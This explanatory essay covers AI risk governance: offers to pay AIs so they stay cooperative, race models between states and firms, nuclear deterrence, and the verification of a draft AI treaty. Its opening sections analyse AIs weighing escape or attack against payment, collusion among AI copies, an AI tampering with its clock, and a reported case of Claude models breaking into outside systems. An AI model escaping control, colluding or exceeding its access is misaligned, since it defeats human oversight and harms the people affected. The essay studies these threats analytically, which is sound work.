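Developers also control almost everything an AI sees, so an honest offer and a fake one can look identical. Safety researchers regularly test models in invented situations, some of which include false offers. This makes an AI doubt real offers, but also real chances to escape. It matters a lot which effect is larger, because the rule compares trust in the promise with confidence in the attack. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends a long record of actual payments, public commitments, and a channel that developers never use for fake offers. Promises of small, quick payments are the easiest to believe. An AI with unlimited goals would want promises about how people will divide the universe after an intelligence explosion, which are much harder to believe.

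### One AI or many?

Salib and Goldstein model all AIs as a single player. They argue that copies with the same goals could act together, and that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. If the AIs are more independent, attacks become harder to organise. Suppose a plot needs 100 AIs and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them does is only 37%. People could make reports more likely by rewarding informants. But copies of one model may all reason the same way, in which case 100 of them are little more likely to report the plot than one.

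Allies also have to share the winnings. If four groups of AIs with different goals split a victory worth 100, each gets 25. For a group that values cooperation with people at 20, the chance of success needed to justify an attack rises from 20% to 80%. Sharing deters an attack this way only if the groups want as much as possible. AIs with diminishing returns, whose goals take few resources, are easy for people to satisfy, but other AIs could also recruit them easily because they would lose almost nothing by sharing a victory.

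The price also depends on how independent the copies of a model are. Developers need to pay only one copy if the copies care about one another's payments as much as their own, but they have to pay every copy if each cares only about itself. Paying a million copies 10 cents a day each would cost $100,000 a day, which a company with that many capable workers could easily afford.

### AIs without stable goals

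The rule assumes that an AI has settled preferences and weighs its options by them. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that real preferences will be messy and depend on the situation, but argues that a general tendency to prefer likely wages to unlikely victories would be enough. That may be true of an AI that at least roughly compares the two, but it doesn't help with one that causes damage without comparing them. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were recklessly carrying out an assigned task, and there is no reason to think an offer of payment would have stopped them.

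Unstable goals also make bargaining harder. If developers might retrain an AI before paying what they promised, the AI has little reason to accept the deal, because the retrained system may no longer want what the original wanted. Developers can avoid this by paying quickly or by setting money aside for the original goal. Salamon mentioned a more extreme solution, an AI that cares so much about its next reward that it never plans an escape taking more than a moment. But she noted that such an AI might tamper with whatever clock its designers used to define the next moment.

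*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies start by measuring how risk-averse their current models are. They could test Shulman's rule more directly by separately varying a model's chance of success and the value of cooperation, in situations the model believes are real. A model that follows the rule should misbehave less when its chance of success falls or cooperation becomes more valuable. If raising the value of cooperation makes no difference, developers cannot rely on better offers to make the model behave.

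## Why might states race, and what would a race do to safety?

A government that expects advanced AI to decide who dominates the world has a reason to build it before its rivals do, even if hurrying is dangerous. When Shulman wrote about arms control in 2009, several writers wanted regulation to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that countries would compete instead, and some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong described three differences between AI and nuclear weapons: a small lead in AI might become a decisive one, the research itself might cause a catastrophe, and an agreement would be harder to verify and enforce.

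### How a lead of months could become decisive

A new weapon rarely upsets the balance between leading militaries. A state with slightly worse drones than its rival can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. Shulman and Armstrong argued that an intelligence explosion would be different because it would speed up the invention of every later weapon. A rival only months behind on the calendar could be many technological generations behind by the time its own explosion began:

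generations ahead = lead × speed-up in research ÷ normal length of a generation

Suppose a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years to develop. The table shows how many generations ahead the leader would be.

| Lead | Research at normal speed | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 years | 0.4 | 4 | 20 |

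A state many generations ahead would be much more likely to be able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely than a state only one generation ahead.

Shulman and Armstrong looked at nuclear history to judge how long a lead might plausibly be. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps between successive countries ranged from three to eight years, even though the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the bomb, had formally included Britain and been infiltrated by Soviet spies.

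The size of the speed-up matters as much as the lead. If weapons research sped up only three- to sixfold, as Eth and Davidson guessed for AI software, an 18-month lead would amount to less than one generation of weapons. States also have to build the weapons they design. If construction took two years, the rival could use that time to steal the designs, enlarge its own arsenal or attack, though the delay itself would not shrink the leader's eventual advantage.

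### When the research itself is dangerous

Nuclear weapons are dangerous mostly when they are used, but advanced AI could cause a catastrophe during development, because a system with instrumental drives might behave well in tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was strong.

The Manhattan Project is poor evidence of how leaders would act if the risk of catastrophe looked substantial. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead. A more formal analysis came only after the test.

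The American atomic bomb project shows how fear can push a state to race hastily against a rival that is nowhere near winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) partly attribute this haste to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. They quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail.

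In an AI race, the winner would get most of the benefit of speed while everybody shared the risk. Shulman and Armstrong gave the example of adding computing power, which would let AIs think faster or run as more copies. This would speed up research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. The states most optimistic or careless about the danger would tend to take the lead.

### More to gain from control, and more in the way

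Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder. One more nuclear power is a limited threat to the others, because deterrence has been fairly stable and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Any state that starts an intelligence explosion could endanger all the others, by accident or by becoming militarily dominant.

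An agreement would also have to restrict a technology with enormous civilian benefits. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment that inspectors can look for, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Other states can punish a nuclear violator afterwards, but a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore them.

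Inspection looks somewhat easier now than it did in 2011, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres. This may not last, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI systems might help with enforcement by giving some powers enough of an advantage to impose safety rules and slow the later steps.

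### A model of teams cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition wears down safety. The teams could be companies or countries.

- There are **n** teams competing to build the first AI.
- Each team has a capability **c**, a random number between 0 and **µ** (mu). A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level **s** between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
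- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − **e** if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity. It is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose. Economists call the result a Nash equilibrium.

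Suppose µ and e are both 1, and two teams start at full safety without knowing their own or each other's capability. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 1 to it and losing is worth 0, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower their safety.

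As safety falls, winning becomes worth less, and at s = 0.5 a further cut loses a team as much as it gains. Both teams stop there and face a 50% chance of disaster, though neither is more likely to win than if both had stayed at full safety.

Less hostility would have prevented this. If e were 0.5, the first cut in safety would gain a team 0.005 and lose it at least as much, so both teams would stay at full safety.

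Extra teams make cutting corners more attractive. Each of five teams would win only a fifth of the time, so cutting safety by 0.01 loses a team 0.002, compared with 0.005 when there are two teams, while the gain stays the same. With e at 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of knowledge:

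| What each team knows | Probability of disaster | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) | µ < en |
| Only its own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | µ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | µ < e |

If µ is larger than these limits, teams that know nothing take no risks, while the risk for better-informed teams shrinks gradually towards zero. These are the results for some particular cases:

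| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to gamble, and a leader has a strong reason to hurry if it can see a rival close behind.

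Suppose two bitter rivals, with e at 1, know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the other team could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.3, and it would, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, which makes the chance of disaster 70%. If the lead were only 0.05, the chance would be 95%.

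More teams usually make a race more dangerous, but not always. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, the winner of a race with many teams is likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks with safety. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The percentages depend on the assumptions that a team can make disaster impossible by accepting enough delay and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. Each team also chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does.

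### Adding luck and time

In the 2013 model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part by adding a number for how decisive a lead is, and races are usually more dangerous when this number is higher. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and cut more corners when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making everyone's capabilities public is safer than leaving each state to know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. Whether it is good advice to keep rivals uninformed therefore depends heavily on how much a small lead is worth.

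A race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the race is close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race in which states can wait until they understand a technology better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, tends to wait. A capable and very hostile state that is somewhat behind may gamble, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. In that case, letting it catch up reduces the risk. In the same model, safety research can backfire if making a technology a little safer leads states to deploy a much riskier version of it.

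*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that losing ground encourages risk-taking. But the result came from an exploratory analysis of a short, simplified race, and the experiment focused on risks to the individual player rather than to everyone.

Two sides can hold back without a treaty when each can respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose the firms' profits would grow 10% a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can. Keeping to the pace of safety research then lowers their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so both do better by holding back only if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

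Two rivals may race even when both would be better off holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Here, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model concerns firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

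Both results about information can be right. Knowing that a rival is close behind can cause panic when there is no chance to respond later. In a race that continues for years, though, each side needs to see the other's progress to be confident that the other is holding back. An agreement would therefore need to provide information about whether states are complying, not just about who is ahead.

### How much could a common rule slow the race?

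*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI companies. Its model starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get from start to end in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule limiting the share of computing power they spent on making AI more capable, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

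The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The benefit of delay also depends on whether safety research keeps producing useful knowledge in the extra time. The model is more useful for comparing rules. In it, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would cut the risk only to about 54%, because the companies would still race. Restraint by one company would achieve much less than a common rule, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

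Gan finds that if companies all published their advances immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow down to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some results private. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that the net effect of secrecy on safety is unclear, because secretive rivals share fewer ideas about controlling AI but also fewer about making it powerful.

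### Would the winner take all?

States have more reason to race the more they stand to gain from winning. The largest gain would be the power to dictate terms to nuclear-armed rivals, which a state would have only if AI removed those rivals' ability to strike back.

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, doubt that this will happen soon. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

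Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. The oceans cover a vast area, radar barely works in seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to find every one at the same moment. If AI gave the attacker an independent 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%. Even at 99% each, at least one would survive nearly one time in ten.

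AI is better suited to finding missile launchers that travel by road, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study. But the defender can hide launchers under netting, build decoys, or drive faster.

Nobody can test a first strike on the real target, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons trusting that an untested system had found every target. Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the bomb, and that it did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite far better technology.

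He and Lalwani take cyberattacks more seriously, because even leaders in a deep bunker depend on digital networks to reach their forces. They also accept that a fast intelligence explosion could open a dangerous gap if AI advanced faster than other states could adapt. Rivals would notice new satellites or missile defences, but might not notice that an AI had become much better at interpreting existing data.

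The political scientist James Fearon is sceptical too. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a defender's countermeasures. His essay appeared in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

### The case that AI could defeat deterrence

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that nuclear forces have been protected so far because intercepting missiles is too expensive, rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, a state can add missiles more cheaply than its rival can add interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival would have the cost advantage.

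A state with a large AI lead could afford projects that are now too expensive. Radar satellites might detect the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites might find stationary ones in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. More accurate weapons with smaller warheads might also cut the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to launching one.

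Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In the example, the price of an interceptor has to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile it stops.

Even a tenfold cut in cost is ambitious. Research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending at two American rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, so removing those costs entirely would make the product only two or three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects these to become much cheaper too, because their price includes a lot of engineering and testing.

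*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would protect a state only temporarily, because without a comparable AI base it would eventually fail to improve its deterrent fast enough. This is plausible if the gap stays large for many years, but much less so if the leader is only months ahead, because the leader would have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors before its rival caught up. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" but warns that comparisons with nuclear weapons may exaggerate how quickly its effects would arrive.

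States might act on their fears well before anyone could tell whether those fears were justified. Pimpale expects worried nuclear powers to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors detect an attack, which leaves less time to notice a false alarm. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also expect riskier nuclear postures and shorter response times, even if deterrence holds. A race could therefore cause a nuclear war even if no state had gained the advantage its rivals feared.

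### How far apart are the United States and China?

China is a long way behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times the capacity of Huawei's site. The world's stock of AI chips would take a little over two years to grow by that factor at its present rate of about 3.3-fold a year. The comparison between the sites does not measure the gap between the two countries' total computing power.

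The gap between models is smaller. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest public American ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among downloadable models. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so public models are an imperfect guide to the real gap.

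Chips would matter more in an intelligence explosion because they would limit how many automated researchers a country could run. A country with a fourteenth of its rival's chips could run only a fourteenth as many, even if its models were equally good. A lead of months could then widen, unless the country behind stole or copied the leader's improvements.

China may not be trying to win such a race. Rendall and colleagues see no sign in its public behaviour that it is rushing to superintelligence, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies. The United States has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on chip exports. In another interview with Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described the rivalry as a competition to adopt AI rather than an arms race, noting that AI makes up only about 1% of the American defence budget. But companies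 pay for most frontier AI, so low military spending on AI does not rule out a race.

American leaders talk as if they were in an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They reject the common view that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because that view ignores this reaction.

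Some people want the United States to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment and spend the extra time making AI safe. The 2013 model partly supports this, because a leader that can see a wide gap behind it chooses a higher level of safety. But Rendall and colleagues object that China might not stand by while the gap widened, and that the American government has shown little interest in using a lead this way. The present lead would also give the United States little time. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months, and a country only some months ahead could not wait that long on its own.

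## What would an agreement limit, and how could compliance be checked?

If AI progress always needs more computing power, states could slow it by limiting chips and large training runs. If software can keep improving on fixed hardware, they would have to restrict research too, because every gain in efficiency lets developers do more with the computing power they are allowed.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer that obeys the cap can train a model that would have needed nine times as many operations at the start. After four years, it can train one that would have needed 81 times as many. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres. A training run that once needed 10,000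 chips would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. In a software intelligence explosion, the cap would stop holding capability steady much sooner. If efficiency doubled every month, the ninefold gain would take just over three months.

A cap on training compute might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the largest past gains came from algorithms that help only in big training runs. But a government can't be sure of that, so a cautious agreement would limit both compute and research.

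### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that does this. They work at Shulman's old institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary on its reasoning and precedents.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. At first, these two countries would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto the body's decisions.

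The limits on training depend on the number of operations a developer uses:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

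The ban starts at a low level of training compute. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using models like it but could not retrain them extensively.

Other proposals set the ban higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that name a figure, and the highest is 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times the limit in the draft. But if efficiency tripled every year, developers under the lower limit would reach the capability that 10<sup>27</sup> allows today in a little over six years.

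Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly to fit the training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily produce a banned model.

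States would also ban or closely monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions would extend to research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites, which would make the run harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which states might reach and carry out an agreement, as one possible path and not a recommendation. The United States and China start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They then set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their data centres and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage, they negotiate limits and test inspection methods.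 The full agreement takes effect only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, states work out how to build superintelligence safely, and they build it in the sixth.

The draft may already be harder to apply than when it appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to halt development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once AI can do that, limits on new training are not enough, because existing models can look for better algorithms. At Anthropic, AI already leads part of the research under human supervision.

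### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms supply the special memory they need. China's own chip industry is a partial exception, but it is still small. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the draft would halt production where they could not.

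Each state would submit a register of its existing chips, listing their locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would visit the sites and compare the register with sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, enough to fill a hundred secret data centres with 10,000 chips each. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

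Inspectors can also search for hidden data centres from outside, but this gets much harder as the sites get smaller:

| H100s | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of constant power use, and a cooling plant far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with no unusual equipment outside |

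Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites with 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but are much worse at finding smaller ones. A state that worked at concealment might hide somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis of satellite images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The draft's limit of 16 H100s is therefore about 1/600 the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Governments would have to find smaller clusters through compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections and informants. These methods work worst when the government itself is hiding the chips. Even a government searching its own territory in good faith would need time. The treaty text gives states 120 days to register every covered cluster, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable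 allows 100 days for clusters above 100 H100s and two years for the smallest.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to check what the chips are running, because the draft agreement would allow using an existing model but ban training a large new one.

Training a model and running one draw power in different patterns. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and could tell training from running a model, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work and looked for departures from that pattern. This method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained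 training, including training disguised in five different ways.

However, both experiments used a single chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce the number by ignoring alarms on isolated chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once. A more serious problem is that a dishonest operator could secretly train a model while inspectors are making the original recording, and the monitor may then learn to treat training as normal. Measuring the power use of a whole building is even less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that other work can produce the same pattern as training.

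Another approach resembles a financial audit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a system in which an operator declares everything its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers they trust and check that the results match. They also use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total, to check whether the operator has left anything out. If 5% of the declared pieces of work were false, and repeating a false one always exposed it, repeating 60 pieces at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool such checks.

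A cruder method is to make banned work impractical by allowing only slow connections between a data centre's chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so such a data centre could run models for customers but couldn't easily train a frontier model. Better methods for training over slow connections would defeat this, which is one reason the draft restricts research on them.

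### Checking research

Research is much harder to inspect than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cluster that size would be legal and unmonitored under the draft. But researchers need more computing power to test which ideas still work at large scale, and those tests are easier to detect.

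Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that a country is obeying limits on research. Eight concern secret projects, twelve concern known AI organisations, and five concern the use of declared chips. The other three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. States could offer informants money, as well as asylum for them and their families. An American programme that rewards people for reporting financial crime pays 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, so the number worth watching is fairly small. Making the research illegal would also deter many of them. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level.

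He favours automated checks for known organisations. Software could search a company's code, and the work people and AI agents do with its models, for signs of banned research. It could report only suspected violations, so foreign inspectors would not have to read the company's secrets. But the inspectors would need proof that the software has checked everything, and a clever user may be able to trick it.

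Scher also recommends reviewing all training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it would then have to use that algorithm to train a large model. If the biggest data centres are all under inspection, training the model in one of them would expose the discovery. The laboratory could avoid this only if it had a large hidden data centre.

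These checks vary in how much they intrude on people. Whistleblower programmes require little surveillance. The catalogue also includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where they cannot bring their phones, and lie detector tests, whose reliability is unproven. Checking how people use AI models means screening private conversations on a huge scale. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Even a well-meaning inspector could leak a company's methods, which are often short enough to remember.

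Watching people also becomes less useful as AI takes over the research. A secret project that needs 500 human experts has 500 potential informants, while one run by AI might have only a handful. The figures used earlier to count OpenAI's digital workers imply that an H100 produces about 39 million tokens a day. If an automated researcher needs 500,000 tokens for a day's work, 16 H100s could run about 1,250 of them. This estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than current models, and it leaves no chips free for experiments. Still, it shows why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and why the limit of 16 H100s might have to come down.

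### How far nuclear inspection is a guide

Nuclear inspectors work largely by accounting. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors measure it, compare the results with the accounts, and use cameras and seals to check nobody has moved it between visits.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that tracking nuclear material works because obtaining weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a bomb, and both are rare and give off radiation. A state that can account for all its material has shown that it is not building a weapon, even if its scientists know how.

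The system's serious weakness at first was that it concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider access, and Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, because an accurate register of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones.

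Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI agreements would be no harder than what states had already managed with nuclear weapons. He was considering training runs that use thousands of specialised chips, and the comparison is reasonable at that scale. It is much weaker for a limit of 16 chips or a ban on research, for several reasons:

- Chips are not radioactive, so detectors at a border will not find them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.
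- A bomb needs roughly the same amount of plutonium every year, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI model keeps falling.
- An operator can switch a chip from permitted to banned work by loading different software.
- A physical measurement can often settle whether a weapon is legal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned, but which carried different arrangements of warheads. No measurement can yet show that an AI model is safe.

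Nuclear negotiators also chose limits that they could check. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that American and Russian treaties have mainly limited missiles, bombers and other delivery systems because these are relatively easy to observe. Limiting all warheads would have required much more intrusive inspections. The equivalent for AI would be to limit large data centres but not research. That would be a sensible compromise if progress depended on hardware, but a state could comply and still have a software intelligence explosion.

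### Inspection and espionage

Inspectors who can detect cheating can usually learn other things too. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. A state will accept an agreement only if inspections reveal enough about its rival to catch violations, but not enough about itself to give the rival a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions.

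Satellite monitoring largely avoids the problem, because states photograph each other from space with or without an agreement, but on-site inspections do not avoid it. A list of data centres would also identify targets for attack, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk by telling each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Scher and colleagues regard this vulnerability as partly useful, because gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable if a state tries to break out of the agreement.

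Inspections carry a greater risk of theft for AI than for nuclear weapons, because an AI model is a file and a copy works as well as the original. Under the draft, developers planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all their code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. Inspectors would not be allowed to remove data or storage devices from the site, but a company might reasonably doubt that this rule would stop a foreign intelligence service.

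One remedy is to collect less information, for example with a device that examines a training run and reports only whether it exceeded the limit. The country under inspection would need to trust that the device wasn't spying, and the inspectors would need to trust that nobody had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides examine in advance, and small computing clusters that both sides guard. But to prove that a device collects nothing extra, its makers may have to reveal how it works, which could help a cheater evade it.

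For military and intelligence data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Governments would find this easier to accept, but these sites may also be where a rival most suspects a secret project.

### Catching a violation in time

A breakout is an attempt to reach a forbidden capability before other states can stop it. Inspection prevents one only if:

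time to detect + time to respond < time to break out

Suppose a dangerous system takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train with today's algorithms. The table shows how long a hidden data centre would need to train it now, and after two years in which algorithmic efficiency triples annually. It uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about the speed of an H100.

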